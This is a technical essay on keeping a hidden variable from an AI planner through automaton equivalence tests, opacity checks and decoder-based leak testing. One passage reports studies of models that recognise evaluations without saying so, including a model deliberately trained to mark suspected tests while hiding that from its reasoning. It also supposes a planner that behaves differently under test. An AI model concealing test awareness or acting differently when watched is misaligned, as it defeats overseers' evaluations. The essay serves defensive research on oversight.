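Gravity can make a position observable from velocities. For a pendulum 1 m long swinging through small angles, gravity changes the angular velocity by about −0.98 times the angle in 0.1 s, so A has rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.98, 1). If a sensor measures only angular velocity, the observability matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−0.98, 1) and rank 2. A pendulum at rest starts to swing only if it is off-centre, so the angle can be inferred from the velocities.

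This may help explain why the agent trained by Han and colleagues controlled a one-legged robot well from velocities alone. How fast a robot starts to fall depends on how far it is leaning, so its velocities can reveal its lean. Its distance along a flat floor would remain hidden, because gravity pulls equally everywhere on it.

The rank doesn't measure how precisely a planner could estimate a variable. If the 0.98 were 0.0001, the rank would still be 2, but a planner would need extremely accurate sensors or a very long history to estimate the variable. A rank of 1 is more conclusive, because even a perfect speedometer wouldn't reveal the cart's position. A slight dip in the track would change this, because the cart's acceleration would then depend on its position.

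### One automaton with two starting points

Many nonlinear environments can be described by a finite list of states. For each action a and observation o, the designer writes a matrix M(a, o). Its entry for states x and x′ is the probability that, if the planner takes action a in state x, it receives o and the world moves to x′. These matrices form a type of probabilistic automaton, a machine that assigns a probability to a sequence of symbols. Here the symbols are action–observation pairs.

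To find the probability of a sequence of observations, given the actions, the designer starts with a row of probabilities for the initial state, multiplies it by the matrix for each pair in turn, and adds up the entries of the result. When S stays fixed, it affects only which row the designer starts with. Exact removal therefore means that the "staffed" row and the "empty" row give the same probability for every sequence. If d is the difference between the two rows, the condition holds if the entries of d still add up to zero after multiplication by the matrices of any sequence.

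There are infinitely many sequences of action–observation pairs, but if the condition fails, a short sequence is enough to show it. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, proves that for a model with n states, some sequence of at most n − 1 pairs will do so. Trying every sequence up to that length is still infeasible, because with 20 states and 100 possible pairs, there are 10³⁸ sequences of length 19.

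Tzeng (1992), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for the Equivalence of Probabilistic Automata*, showed how to avoid this. The method builds a list of vectors:

1. Put d on the list.
2. Multiply each vector on the list by each matrix.
3. If the result is not a weighted sum of vectors already on the list, add it.
4. When no multiplication gives anything new, check whether the entries of every vector on the list add up to zero.

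The list holds at most n vectors, because no more than n vectors with n entries can be linearly independent. Discarding the others is safe, because multiplying a weighted sum by a matrix gives the same weighted sum of the products. If the entries of each vector on the list add up to zero, the same is true of the vector for every possible sequence, of any length. With 20 states and 100 pairs, the method needs at most 2,000 multiplications. According to Kiefer, the running time of Tzeng's version grows with the fourth power of the number of states, and later versions reduced this to the third power.

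### Running the test on the cooling example

The example with two temperature readings needs four states, one for each combination of staffing and temperature. We assume the rule holds all day, so each reading repeats the previous one if the control room is empty and differs from it if the room is staffed. The chiller setting never changes, so there is one matrix for "warm" and one for "cool". Each state produces its reading before it changes, as in the models studied in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026).

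On an empty day, the building starts in one of the two empty states, each with probability ½, and the same holds for the two staffed states on a staffed day. The difference vector d is the first row below.

| Readings so far | Empty, warm | Empty, cool | Staffed, warm | Staffed, cool | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (d) | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| Warm | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| Cool | 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
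| Warm, warm | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

A warm reading rules out the two cool states, so their entries become 0. The remaining staffed entry then moves from "warm" to "cool", because the temperature changes on staffed days. The vector for "cool" equals d minus the vector for "warm", so the algorithm discards it.

The first three sums are zero, so a check of single readings finds no leak. The algorithm detects the leak after two warm readings, where the sum is ½ because that sequence has probability ½ on empty days and 0 on staffed ones.

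Now suppose the designer replaces the readings with those from a simulation of an empty building. The staffed states then behave like the empty ones, and the vector after "warm" becomes (½, 0, −½, 0). A second warm reading gives the same vector, and a cool one gives all zeros. The list is complete after two vectors and four multiplications, and the entries of both vectors add up to zero. This proves that every sequence of readings has the same probability on staffed and empty days.

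The command that asks the control room for permission adds a matrix for "ask, reply". Someone replies only on staffed days, so this matrix turns d into (0, 0, −½, −½), whose entries add up to −1. The test fails even if the planner has never sent the command. How often the room is staffed doesn't affect the result, because the test compares the two kinds of day directly.

In *Language Equivalence for Probabilistic Automata*, Worrell, Kiefer and colleagues implemented Tzeng's algorithm and others for such tests, and used them to check protocols meant to keep a sender anonymous. Their own randomised algorithm was significantly faster than the deterministic ones, but it has a small chance of error, which the user can set.

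A related method could be used to look for unsafe habits among the staff. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Kiefer and Tang, 2020) gives polynomial-time algorithms for models that leave some choices open. The algorithms find a rule that makes those choices based only on the current state and makes two models distinguishable. If the open choices were how staff set the vents, such a rule would be a habit that reveals S.

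The main obstacle is the number of states. A model of ten rooms with ten temperature levels each has 10¹⁰ states, and cubing that gives 10³⁰ operations for each action–observation pair. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, this would take about 30 million years. The test is therefore practical for small, deliberately simple interfaces, or for models that group many states together.

### When the two distributions are only close

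In a real building, staffing would almost always change some probability slightly, and the equivalence test would detect the difference but not measure its size. A natural measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of histories, between a set's probability on staffed days and its probability on empty days. If both kinds of day are equally common, a planner's best guess of S is right with probability (1 + distance) / 2. A reading that matches S 55% of the time gives a distance of 0.1.

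This distance is much harder to calculate than equivalence is to check. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018) proves that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether the distance exceeds a given threshold. Even approximating the distance is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which no efficient method is known. One extreme case is easy, though. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) shows that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an observer could eventually tell two models apart with certainty from a single endless sequence.

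The undecidability result applies to runs of unlimited length. The cooling planner's day has 288 steps, so a designer could in principle calculate the exact distance by adding up the differences for every possible history. With only two possible readings per step, there would be about 5 × 10⁸⁶ histories. However, a designer rarely needs the exact distance. A limit on how much each step can reveal, such as the ratio budget, gives an upper bound on the distance for the whole day without listing any histories.

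### Listing the states that remain possible

To check opacity, algorithms compute every list of possible states that the planner could infer from its observations. They start with all possible initial states. For each possible observation, they work out which states could follow and record these as a new list, then repeat the process from each new list until no more appear. They then check whether any list contains only secret states.

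In the original cooling example, the first list contains all four states. A warm reading leaves "empty, warm" and "staffed, cool". If the next reading is cool, only "staffed, warm" remains, so the planner can deduce that the room is staffed. The procedure finds seven lists in all.

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists, and sometimes a large share of them can occur. Suppose any warm reading may start a hidden timer that runs for 20 steps. The model has 21 states, because the timer is either off or at one of 20 positions. At every step, the timer could be off, or it could have started at any warm reading among the last 20. Each pattern of warm and cool readings therefore gives a different list, so there are 2²⁰ lists, about a million. A 60-step timer would give about 10¹⁸.

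The equivalence test would keep at most 21 vectors for the 20-step timer. It can discard a vector that is the difference of two others, but lists of possible states can't be subtracted. Yin describes the exponential construction as unavoidable in general. Checking opacity is PSPACE-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time on some models. Systems built from several interacting modules can be even harder to check.

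A designer can look for a stricter condition that is easier to check. Cassez and colleagues compare three guarantees for users who share a clock. Checking that Low can't rule out any sequence of High inputs is PSPACE-complete, and nondeducibility on strategies is harder, at EXPSPACE-complete. The third guarantee takes only polynomial time. It requires an "unwinding relation", a way of pairing states so that:

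- the initial state is paired with itself;
- paired states look the same to Low;
- whatever High does in either state, every possible move from one has a matching move from the other that leads to another pair.

If such a pairing exists, the other two guarantees hold as well. A system may still be safe without one, and Cassez and colleagues give an example of such a system that satisfies nondeducibility on strategies. A designer who is still choosing how to build a system can choose a version that passes this easy test. But like the other two guarantees, a pairing still lets the planner become almost certain of the hidden variable's value.

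### Questions that no algorithm can answer in general

Those opacity checks determine whether a revealing history exists. A designer may also want to know how likely such a history could become if the planner chose its actions well. *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* (Bérard, Chatterjee and Sznajder, 2014) studies this with a "scheduler", which chooses the actions and tries to help an observer learn the secret. The paper defines probabilistic disclosure as the highest probability, over all schedulers, that the observations prove the secret is true. The cooling planner would be both the scheduler and the observer.

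The answer depends on how much the scheduler sees and remembers. In the table, "exponential" means that an algorithm exists but takes exponential time on some models.

| Question | Scheduler sees the full state | Partial view, unlimited memory | Partial view, finite memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the highest probability of disclosure? | Computable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Is disclosure impossible, except with probability 0? | Decidable | Undecidable | Exponential |
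| Can some scheduler make disclosure certain? | Decidable | Undecidable in general, exponential for some simpler secrets | Exponential |

If the planner had a full view, the calculation would take time polynomial in the size of the model, though exponential in the size of the secret's description. Because the planner has only a partial view, no general algorithm can determine whether the planner's chance of proving that the room is staffed could exceed 1%.

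Some restricted versions of the problem can still be solved. Every real planner has finite memory, which makes the two yes-or-no questions decidable, although it doesn't help with calculating the probability. If the run has a fixed length, there are only finitely many histories and deterministic policies to check. The designer can also calculate an upper limit by assuming a scheduler that sees everything. Such a scheduler could follow any policy available to the planner, so if its highest probability of disclosure is 1%, the planner's can't be higher. This limit may be far above the planner's actual maximum, because many of the scheduler's choices could depend on facts the planner can't observe.

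These results also don't affect the equivalence test. When S is fixed and the model is finite, exact removal can be checked in polynomial time against a planner with unlimited memory.

Some researchers have made the broader claim that containing an advanced AI system is impossible in principle. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) discusses a 2021 version by Alfonseca and colleagues that relies on the halting problem. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. A planner could be built to run some program P and turn off the building's cooling if P finishes. A checker that could always predict whether such a planner would turn off the cooling could also determine whether P finishes, so no such checker can exist.

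Fox partly disagrees with the conclusion. Rice's theorem, a general result of this kind, covers properties that depend only on which output a program gives for each input. Properties of how a program works, such as how many internal states it has, can be decidable, so Fox argues that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained isn't necessarily impossible. That distinction may not help much here, because turning off the cooling is an output. Fox also makes a point more useful to a designer, which is that someone can still prove something about a particular program even though the theorem rules out a method that works for every program.

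An information limit avoids much of the problem because its exact condition must hold for every policy, so the designer analyses the building and the interface rather than the planner's program. The difficulty returns if the environment contains arbitrary programs. For example, if the planner exchanges messages with another agent that knows S and can run any code, deciding whether that agent will ever mention S is as hard as the halting problem. The designer could avoid this by keeping S from the other agent too, or by limiting that agent to a few fixed messages whose choice and timing don't depend on S.

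### What the model leaves out

These proofs all apply to a model, whose numbers may be wrong. Suppose the model gives each reading a 50% chance of being warm whether or not the room is staffed, but the true chance is 51% on staffed days and 49% on empty ones. The model would pass the equivalence test, but if the readings are independent, a planner that counted the warm ones over a day could guess S correctly about 63% of the time. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) shows that an arbitrarily small difference in transition probabilities can lead to a total variation distance of 1, which would eventually let the planner determine S with certainty.

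More data can correct a wrong number in a model, but it can't fill every gap. Zubia and Jansen point out that different hidden Markov models, which have hidden states and observations but no actions, can give exactly the same distribution of observations. More observations then can't show which model is right. The models would make the same predictions for the existing sensors, but their predictions could differ for a sensor that the designer added later.

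A more serious error is to omit a channel from the model. Cassez and colleagues note that definitions of security for users without a shared clock do not rule out leaks through timing, although attackers have worked out cryptographic keys from how long a computation took. A model can include timing if its author thinks to add it. *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) extends the equivalence test to automata that add up a cost as they run. Its case study uses the cost to represent the computing time of RSA, a widely used encryption method, whose vulnerability to a timing attack depends on whether such automata are equivalent.

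The designer should therefore include every item from the inventory in the model. But each added item can multiply the number of states, so designers may be strongly tempted to leave out those that seem least likely to matter. In the cooling example, the simulated readings passed the test in a model with only two possible observations, warm and cool. If the software delivers readings a second late on staffed days, the planner can infer S from the arrival time of its first reading. The test still passes because the model doesn't distinguish late readings from punctual ones. If it did, the test would fail at the first step.

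## Testing a limit by trying to recover the variable

Testers can check a limit by trying to recover S from recordings of the real building, which include effects that the designer left out of the model, such as late readings. They record many histories for which they know S, train a model called a decoder to guess S from them, and count how often it guesses correctly on new histories. If the decoder does reliably better than chance, the histories leak S, but a failure to beat chance is much harder to interpret.

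### Running the test

For the cooling planner, testers could proceed as follows:

1. Toss a coin each morning to decide whether staff use the control room, and keep the result away from the planner.
2. Vary who controls the chillers. On some days the planner does, and on others a script sends random commands or commands chosen to reveal S.
3. Record every action and everything that reaches the planner, including arrival times.
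4. Train several decoders on some of the days and pick the best one.
5. Score that decoder on days that played no part in training or choosing it.

If S followed an ordinary rota, a decoder could succeed by learning the calendar. Setting S by coin toss rules this out, so any lasting success has to come from the effects of staffing. A deployed planner would also have the calendar, and the test doesn't measure how much that would help it recover S.

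Random commands are not enough to find every leak. Turning the chillers down for an hour shows how fast the control room warms, but a script that picks one of ten commands at random every five minutes would choose that command twelve times in a row only about once in a trillion attempts. Testers need scripts that hold each setting for a long time and use every command, including the ones the planner never sends. They could also train a separate agent rewarded only for guessing S correctly at the end of the day.

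Testers should score each script separately. Suppose the script used on one day in ten includes a request to the control room for permission, and the reply reveals S. A decoder that is right on all of those days and guesses at chance on the rest is only 55% accurate overall. On the request days alone, five correct guesses out of five would happen by luck only 3% of the time.

Testers must keep all the readings from one day together, either in the training data or in the test data. Otherwise the decoder could identify a day by its weather and reuse what it learned in training about whether the room was staffed that day. Testers can check for this mistake by shuffling the values of S among the days and repeating the whole procedure. If the decoder still beats chance, they handled the data wrongly.

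### How many episodes the test needs

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses this procedure as a statistical test of whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. Here the two sets are the histories from staffed days and from empty days. If the distributions are the same, each guess on a new day is right with probability ½, and the accuracy over n test days has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n.

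Suppose the decoder's true accuracy is ½ + ε. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real leak. Rearranging Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the number of test days:

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(¼ − ε²)) / ε]²

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection.

| True accuracy of the decoder | Test episodes needed | Time in one building |
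|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 5 months |
| 55% | 620 | 1.7 years |
| 52% | 3,900 | 11 years |
| 51% | 15,500 | 42 years |

With 620 test days, the decoder has to be right on at least 331 of them, or 53.4%, to count as having found a leak. It has to be trained on other days. A more flexible decoder can find subtler patterns but needs more training data, which leaves fewer days for the test.

Few designers can wait 42 years. They could use a simulator, but it would include only the leaks its developers had thought of. They could use many buildings, but each may leak information in different ways. They could also toss the coin every hour, but that would test only how much the planner learns in an hour and miss clues that add up over a day.

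When a leak is rare but complete, testing for it by accuracy takes more data than necessary. Suppose an error message reveals S on 2% of days. The decoder's accuracy would be only 51%, and detecting the leak from accuracy alone would take about 15,500 days. If testers decide in advance to count only the days on which the decoder assigns more than 95% probability to one value of S, they need about five such days, which they could expect to collect in 250 days. The decoder can recognise the message only if it appeared in the training data. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) also finds that a test based on accuracy is less sensitive than the best possible test, which matters most when data are scarce and the signal is weak.

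Trying many decoders on the same test days raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Testers should therefore choose the decoder before they look at the test days.

### What a successful decoder proves

A decoder can give a probability for each value of S instead of a single guess. Let q(s | h) be the probability it gives to the value s after reading the history h. Its loss L is the average of −log₂ q for the true value, so it pays little for being confidently right and a lot for being confidently wrong. The loss has two parts:

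L = H(S | h) + the cost of giving wrong probabilities

The second part is never negative, so L is at least H(S | h), the uncertainty that the history leaves. Subtracting both from H(S) gives a lower bound on the leak:

I(S; h) ≥ H(S) − L

Suppose S is a fair coin flip. If a decoder gives its favoured value a probability of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time, its average loss is 0.61 bits, so the history contains at least 0.39 bits about S. If it is right just as often but always assigns a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 1.01 bits and the bound falls below zero. Testers can avoid this problem by using only the decoder's guesses and ignoring its probabilities. If the guesses have accuracy p, the history contains at least 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For p = 0.85, this is again 0.39 bits.

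The loss has to be measured on days the decoder was not trained on, because it can memorise its training days. The measured loss is also only an estimate. A decoder that assigns probability 0.55 to the value it predicts and is right 55% of the time indicates a leak of 0.007 bits, but the standard error after 620 days is 0.006 bits.

Researchers who test whether a chip's power use reveals its cryptographic keys use the same bound. *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators* (Masure, Cassiers and colleagues) calls H(S) − L the "perceived information", which never exceeds the true mutual information. The planner could therefore learn at least H(S) − L about S.

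### Why a failed decoder proves much less

In the example with two temperature readings, the pair reveals S completely. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted readings, can't represent "the readings differ". Its best prediction is 0.5 every day, which gives a loss of 1 bit and a lower bound of zero. A small neural network trained on the same days could recover the full bit.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines information relative to the models an observer can use. For a family of models V, the usable information is the lowest loss any model in V can achieve without the history, minus the lowest loss any model in V can achieve with it. If V contains every possible model, this equals the ordinary mutual information. In the paper's example, intercepted messages are useless to a reader who can't break the code, much as the old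 staffing reports were useless to a planner that couldn't find the 128-digit seed. Decoding the messages makes their information usable without increasing the mutual information.

A family of models can always match the lowest loss of any smaller family it contains, and may beat it. A decoder's failure is therefore only weak evidence that a planner able to use models outside the decoder's family can't recover the variable. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) notes that in tests of this kind, a poor decoder doesn't cause false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss.

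No decoder is best for every system. In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) run a system on chosen secrets and train models on its outputs to estimate the smallest error that any guesser could achieve. Some of their methods are certain to reach the right answer with unlimited data, but no method's performance is guaranteed with a limited amount. In one artificial system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting how often each output occurred with each secret took 35,016 examples to give a precise estimate, while guessing the secret of the most similar recorded output took 333. In a system they designed to mislead the second method, counting took 22,908 examples and the second method took 29,863. They recommend trying several methods.

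Rare leaks may never appear in the test data. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if something happens once in N episodes on average, a sample of N episodes has at least a 25% chance of missing it. For large N the chance is about 37%. A message that reveals S on average once in 1,000 days has a 54% chance of never appearing in 620 days of testing. Finding no such message in 620 days rules out only rates above about 0.5% of days, at 95% confidence.

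Their main theorem limits how large a leak can be certified. If a method makes no assumptions about the distribution and its lower bounds are valid 99% of the time, it will almost never report a bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples, which is 35 bits for 15,500 days. This doesn't hinder a test for a single bit such as S. But the step-by-step occupancy log described earlier can reveal up to 288 bits a day, and certifying that much would take about 10⁴² days. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a proof that MINE, the estimator Lambrechts and colleagues used, needs only a moderate number of samples.

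### Decoders that helped to build the protection

A designer might adjust the simulated readings or the balancing heater until a decoder can no longer guess S. Its failure then mainly shows that the adjustment worked against that particular decoder.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how misleading this can be. They trained a network to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding the writer's race, which an earlier study had estimated from location and choice of words. At the same time, they trained a second network, the adversary, to predict race from the first network's internal representation of the tweet, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. Half the tweets came from each racial group, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

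| How a network guessed race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The adversary, during training | 49.0% |
| A new network, after training | 56.0% |
| A new network, on tweets not used in training | 59.7% |
| A new network, with no attempt at removal | 64.5% |
| A network trained on the text to guess race | 83.9% |

Some information about race remained even though the adversary seemed to show that it had gone. A new network with exactly the same design as the adversary, trained on the same tweets after the first network had stopped changing, could still find some of it. When the first network's task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new network guessed race correctly 63.1% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries and several at once, which reduced the leak but did not fully remove it. Testers should therefore train new decoders after the designer has finished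 the protection, preferably of kinds the designer didn't use.

### Planting a leak that the decoder must find

Testers can use a positive control to check whether a decoder's failure is evidence that the variable is absent. They plant a leak of known size and see whether the decoder finds it. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the new network's 64.5% accuracy without removal serves as a positive control, because it shows that the network could find race in a representation that contained it.

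For the cooling planner, testers could copy the recorded histories and change one temperature reading a day so that the parity of its last digit matches S on 55% of days. If the decoder misses this in 620 test days, its failure on the original recordings is poor evidence that they contain no information about S. Other planted leaks should depend on a combination of two distant readings, on a slight delay, or on a message that appears on only a few days. People who aren't training the decoder should plant the leaks, because a decoder built to check the last digit would pass without being good at finding other leaks.

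Even a well-designed test with 80% power will miss about two out of ten planted leaks of the size it was designed to detect. If it misses most of them, the decoder is too weak or has too few training days.

Changing recordings tests only the decoder. To test the scripts, someone has to plant a leak in the running system, such as an undocumented command whose reply depends on S. If no script sends that command, the scripts could miss a real leak of the same kind. A planted leak shows only that the test can find similar leaks, so the inventory of routes to the planner is a good guide to which leaks to plant.

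### Reading the planner's memory or asking the planner

Testers should train decoders on the full history, because checking only the planner's internal memory can miss a leak. The memory comes from the history, so if a decoder can recover S from the memory, the history must have leaked it. But the absence of S from the memory proves little. A network may store no trace of a variable that its current task doesn't require, and Lambrechts and colleagues saw information about irrelevant variables decline during training. The planner's logs could still contain everything required to work S out later, for instance after an operator gives it a new task.

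Asking the planner whether the room is staffed gives weaker evidence still. It may work out the answer only when asked, or it may have already worked it out and not report it. Recent studies of whether language models recognise tests show how far a model's answers can differ from the information it holds. Whether a model is being tested is also a practical example of a protected variable, since designers often want to hide it from the model.

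The UK AI Security Institute compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

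Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and built a positive control for the problem. They first trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it on edited examples so that it would stop discussing tests or the sign in its written reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each answer that didn't depend on what the model wrote about its situation.

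On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers but only 17% of the time mentioned in its reasoning that it was answering a test question. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers. Telling the model in its instructions that it was being evaluated raised this to 94.3%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on every benchmark where the researchers tried this.

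They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared, using three kinds of method:

- Ten linear probes, which look for a particular direction in the numbers inside the network.
- 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which translates internal activity into words the model might be about to use.
- Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

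The researchers built all three methods on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. They scored each by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen answer with the sign above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Across four benchmarks, the best probe had a median score of 0.661, the best version of the lens 0.717 and the best oracle 0.632. On one benchmark, all three were close to chance. These figures overstate how well the methods work, because each comes from the best of many versions.

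The study covers one model, and the sign is an imperfect label. The sign mostly followed the format of test questions rather than cues about the intent behind a request. It appeared in at most 6.3% of answers on two benchmarks in which the model used tools, as a planner would, even when the instructions stated that the task was an evaluation. The results still give testers little reason to treat a failure to find information in a planner's internal activity as proof that the planner lacks it.

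A planner that recognises a test could also behave differently during it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. Donnelly and colleagues describe mixed evidence on how much this recognition changes behaviour, including a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects in open-weight models. The cooling planner might avoid the permission request during a test and send it afterwards. Scripts solve this part of the problem, because the reply reveals S in the recordings whether the planner or a script sends the request.

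### Facts that never vary

The procedure depends on setting S by coin toss. Suppose the designer instead wants to hide the existence of an override in the control room. The override exists every day, so a decoder that always outputs "yes" is always right, without reading anything. The override's existence therefore has zero entropy in the recordings and zero mutual information with the history, even if a manual in the planner's files describes the override in detail.

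A comment under Christiano's post, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, raises this problem for facts about people. Measuring whether a model knows something requires an adversary that doesn't already know it, and nobody can repeat the whole training process in worlds where people are different. One option it discusses is to give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn the facts itself, but then the model might know them and easily hide that knowledge from the adversary.

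Testers can sometimes vary a fixed fact artificially. They could simulate many buildings, give half of them an override, and check whether a decoder can use the planner's histories to tell which buildings have one. This would find leaks through error messages or the menu of commands. To test for leaks through training data, they could fine-tune copies of a small model on different versions of a fact, much as the experiment with the unnamed "City 50337" used five different cities. Neither test shows whether the real planner was trained on text about the real override.

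### When the planner is stronger than the decoder

A decoder has some advantages over the planner. It trains on days labeled with the true value of S, it can read the day's whole history before answering, and testers can give it as much time as they like. But the planner may have more background knowledge and computing power. Testers can narrow that gap by building one of the decoders from the planner's own model, giving it the same tools and documents, and training it to guess S.

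They can also compare decoders of increasing size. If accuracy rises from 50% to 52% to 54% as the decoders grow, a stronger planner will probably do better than the largest of them. If accuracy stays at chance while each decoder finds the planted leaks, the result is somewhat reassuring, but a larger model might still find a pattern that none of them could.

Xu and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee by proving that usable information is close to its estimate from data if the family of models is simple enough. If the models' probabilities always lie between 0.1 and 0.9, their bound for 15,500 episodes at 95% confidence leaves a margin of 0.14 bits, plus an amount that grows with the complexity of the family. That is far more than the 0.0003 bits available from a slight daily shift that allows 51% accuracy. Masure and colleagues obtain an upper limit on what any model in a family could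 extract by scoring the family's best model on its own training data, which gives a score that is too high on average. This requires finding the best model for those data, which is hard to ensure for neural networks, and they acknowledge that the result "loses connection to MI" (mutual information).

An upper limit on the mutual information would apply to every planner. Masure and colleagues describe one based on counting outcomes, but its convergence slows exponentially as the number of measurements in each recording grows. Counting can work for very small interfaces, such as one where the planner receives a single reading a day with four possible values and makes no earlier choices. After 10,000 staffed and 10,000 empty episodes, testers could say with 95% confidence that no planner, however capable, would guess S with an accuracy more than about two percentage points above the estimate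 from the counts. With 288 readings a day, hardly any history would occur twice, so the counts would be of little use.

If a planner may be much stronger than any available decoder, its designer should rely on removing the dependence on the variable and on proofs based on a model. The designer should use decoders to look for mistakes in both.

### When to test again

Cherubin and colleagues assume that the system under test does not change over time. After several kinds of change, a failed attempt to recover S is therefore no longer evidence that S is hidden. A leak that testers have found remains until someone closes it.

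| Change | Why the earlier result no longer applies |
|---|---|
| Longer episodes | The planner can combine more clues about the same value |
| New tools or commands | The planner can produce histories that no script produced |
| Longer memory or access to old records | The planner can compare days that the test kept separate |
| A new or retrained planner | It may be stronger than the decoders and know more |
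| New sensors, software, staff habits or seasons | The same actions may lead to different observations |

Lengthening episodes can turn a negligible leak into a serious one. If one day's history is enough to guess the hidden variable with 51% accuracy, a test on 620 days has only about a 13% chance of detecting the leak. But if the variable stays the same all year, a planner that combined the guesses from 365 such days would be right about 65% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

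A result from one building may not hold in another that looks identical. CESCA Lab's *side-channel analysis* notes that even chips from the same batch differ slightly, so they leak information differently.

Testers can sometimes reuse old recordings when the planner changes. If scripts controlled the chillers, the recordings still show what the building's responses to those commands reveal about the hidden variable, and testers can train a stronger decoder on them. They should set aside some days to test that decoder, since days already used to compare decoders no longer give a fair score. They will need new recordings for commands that only the new planner would send.
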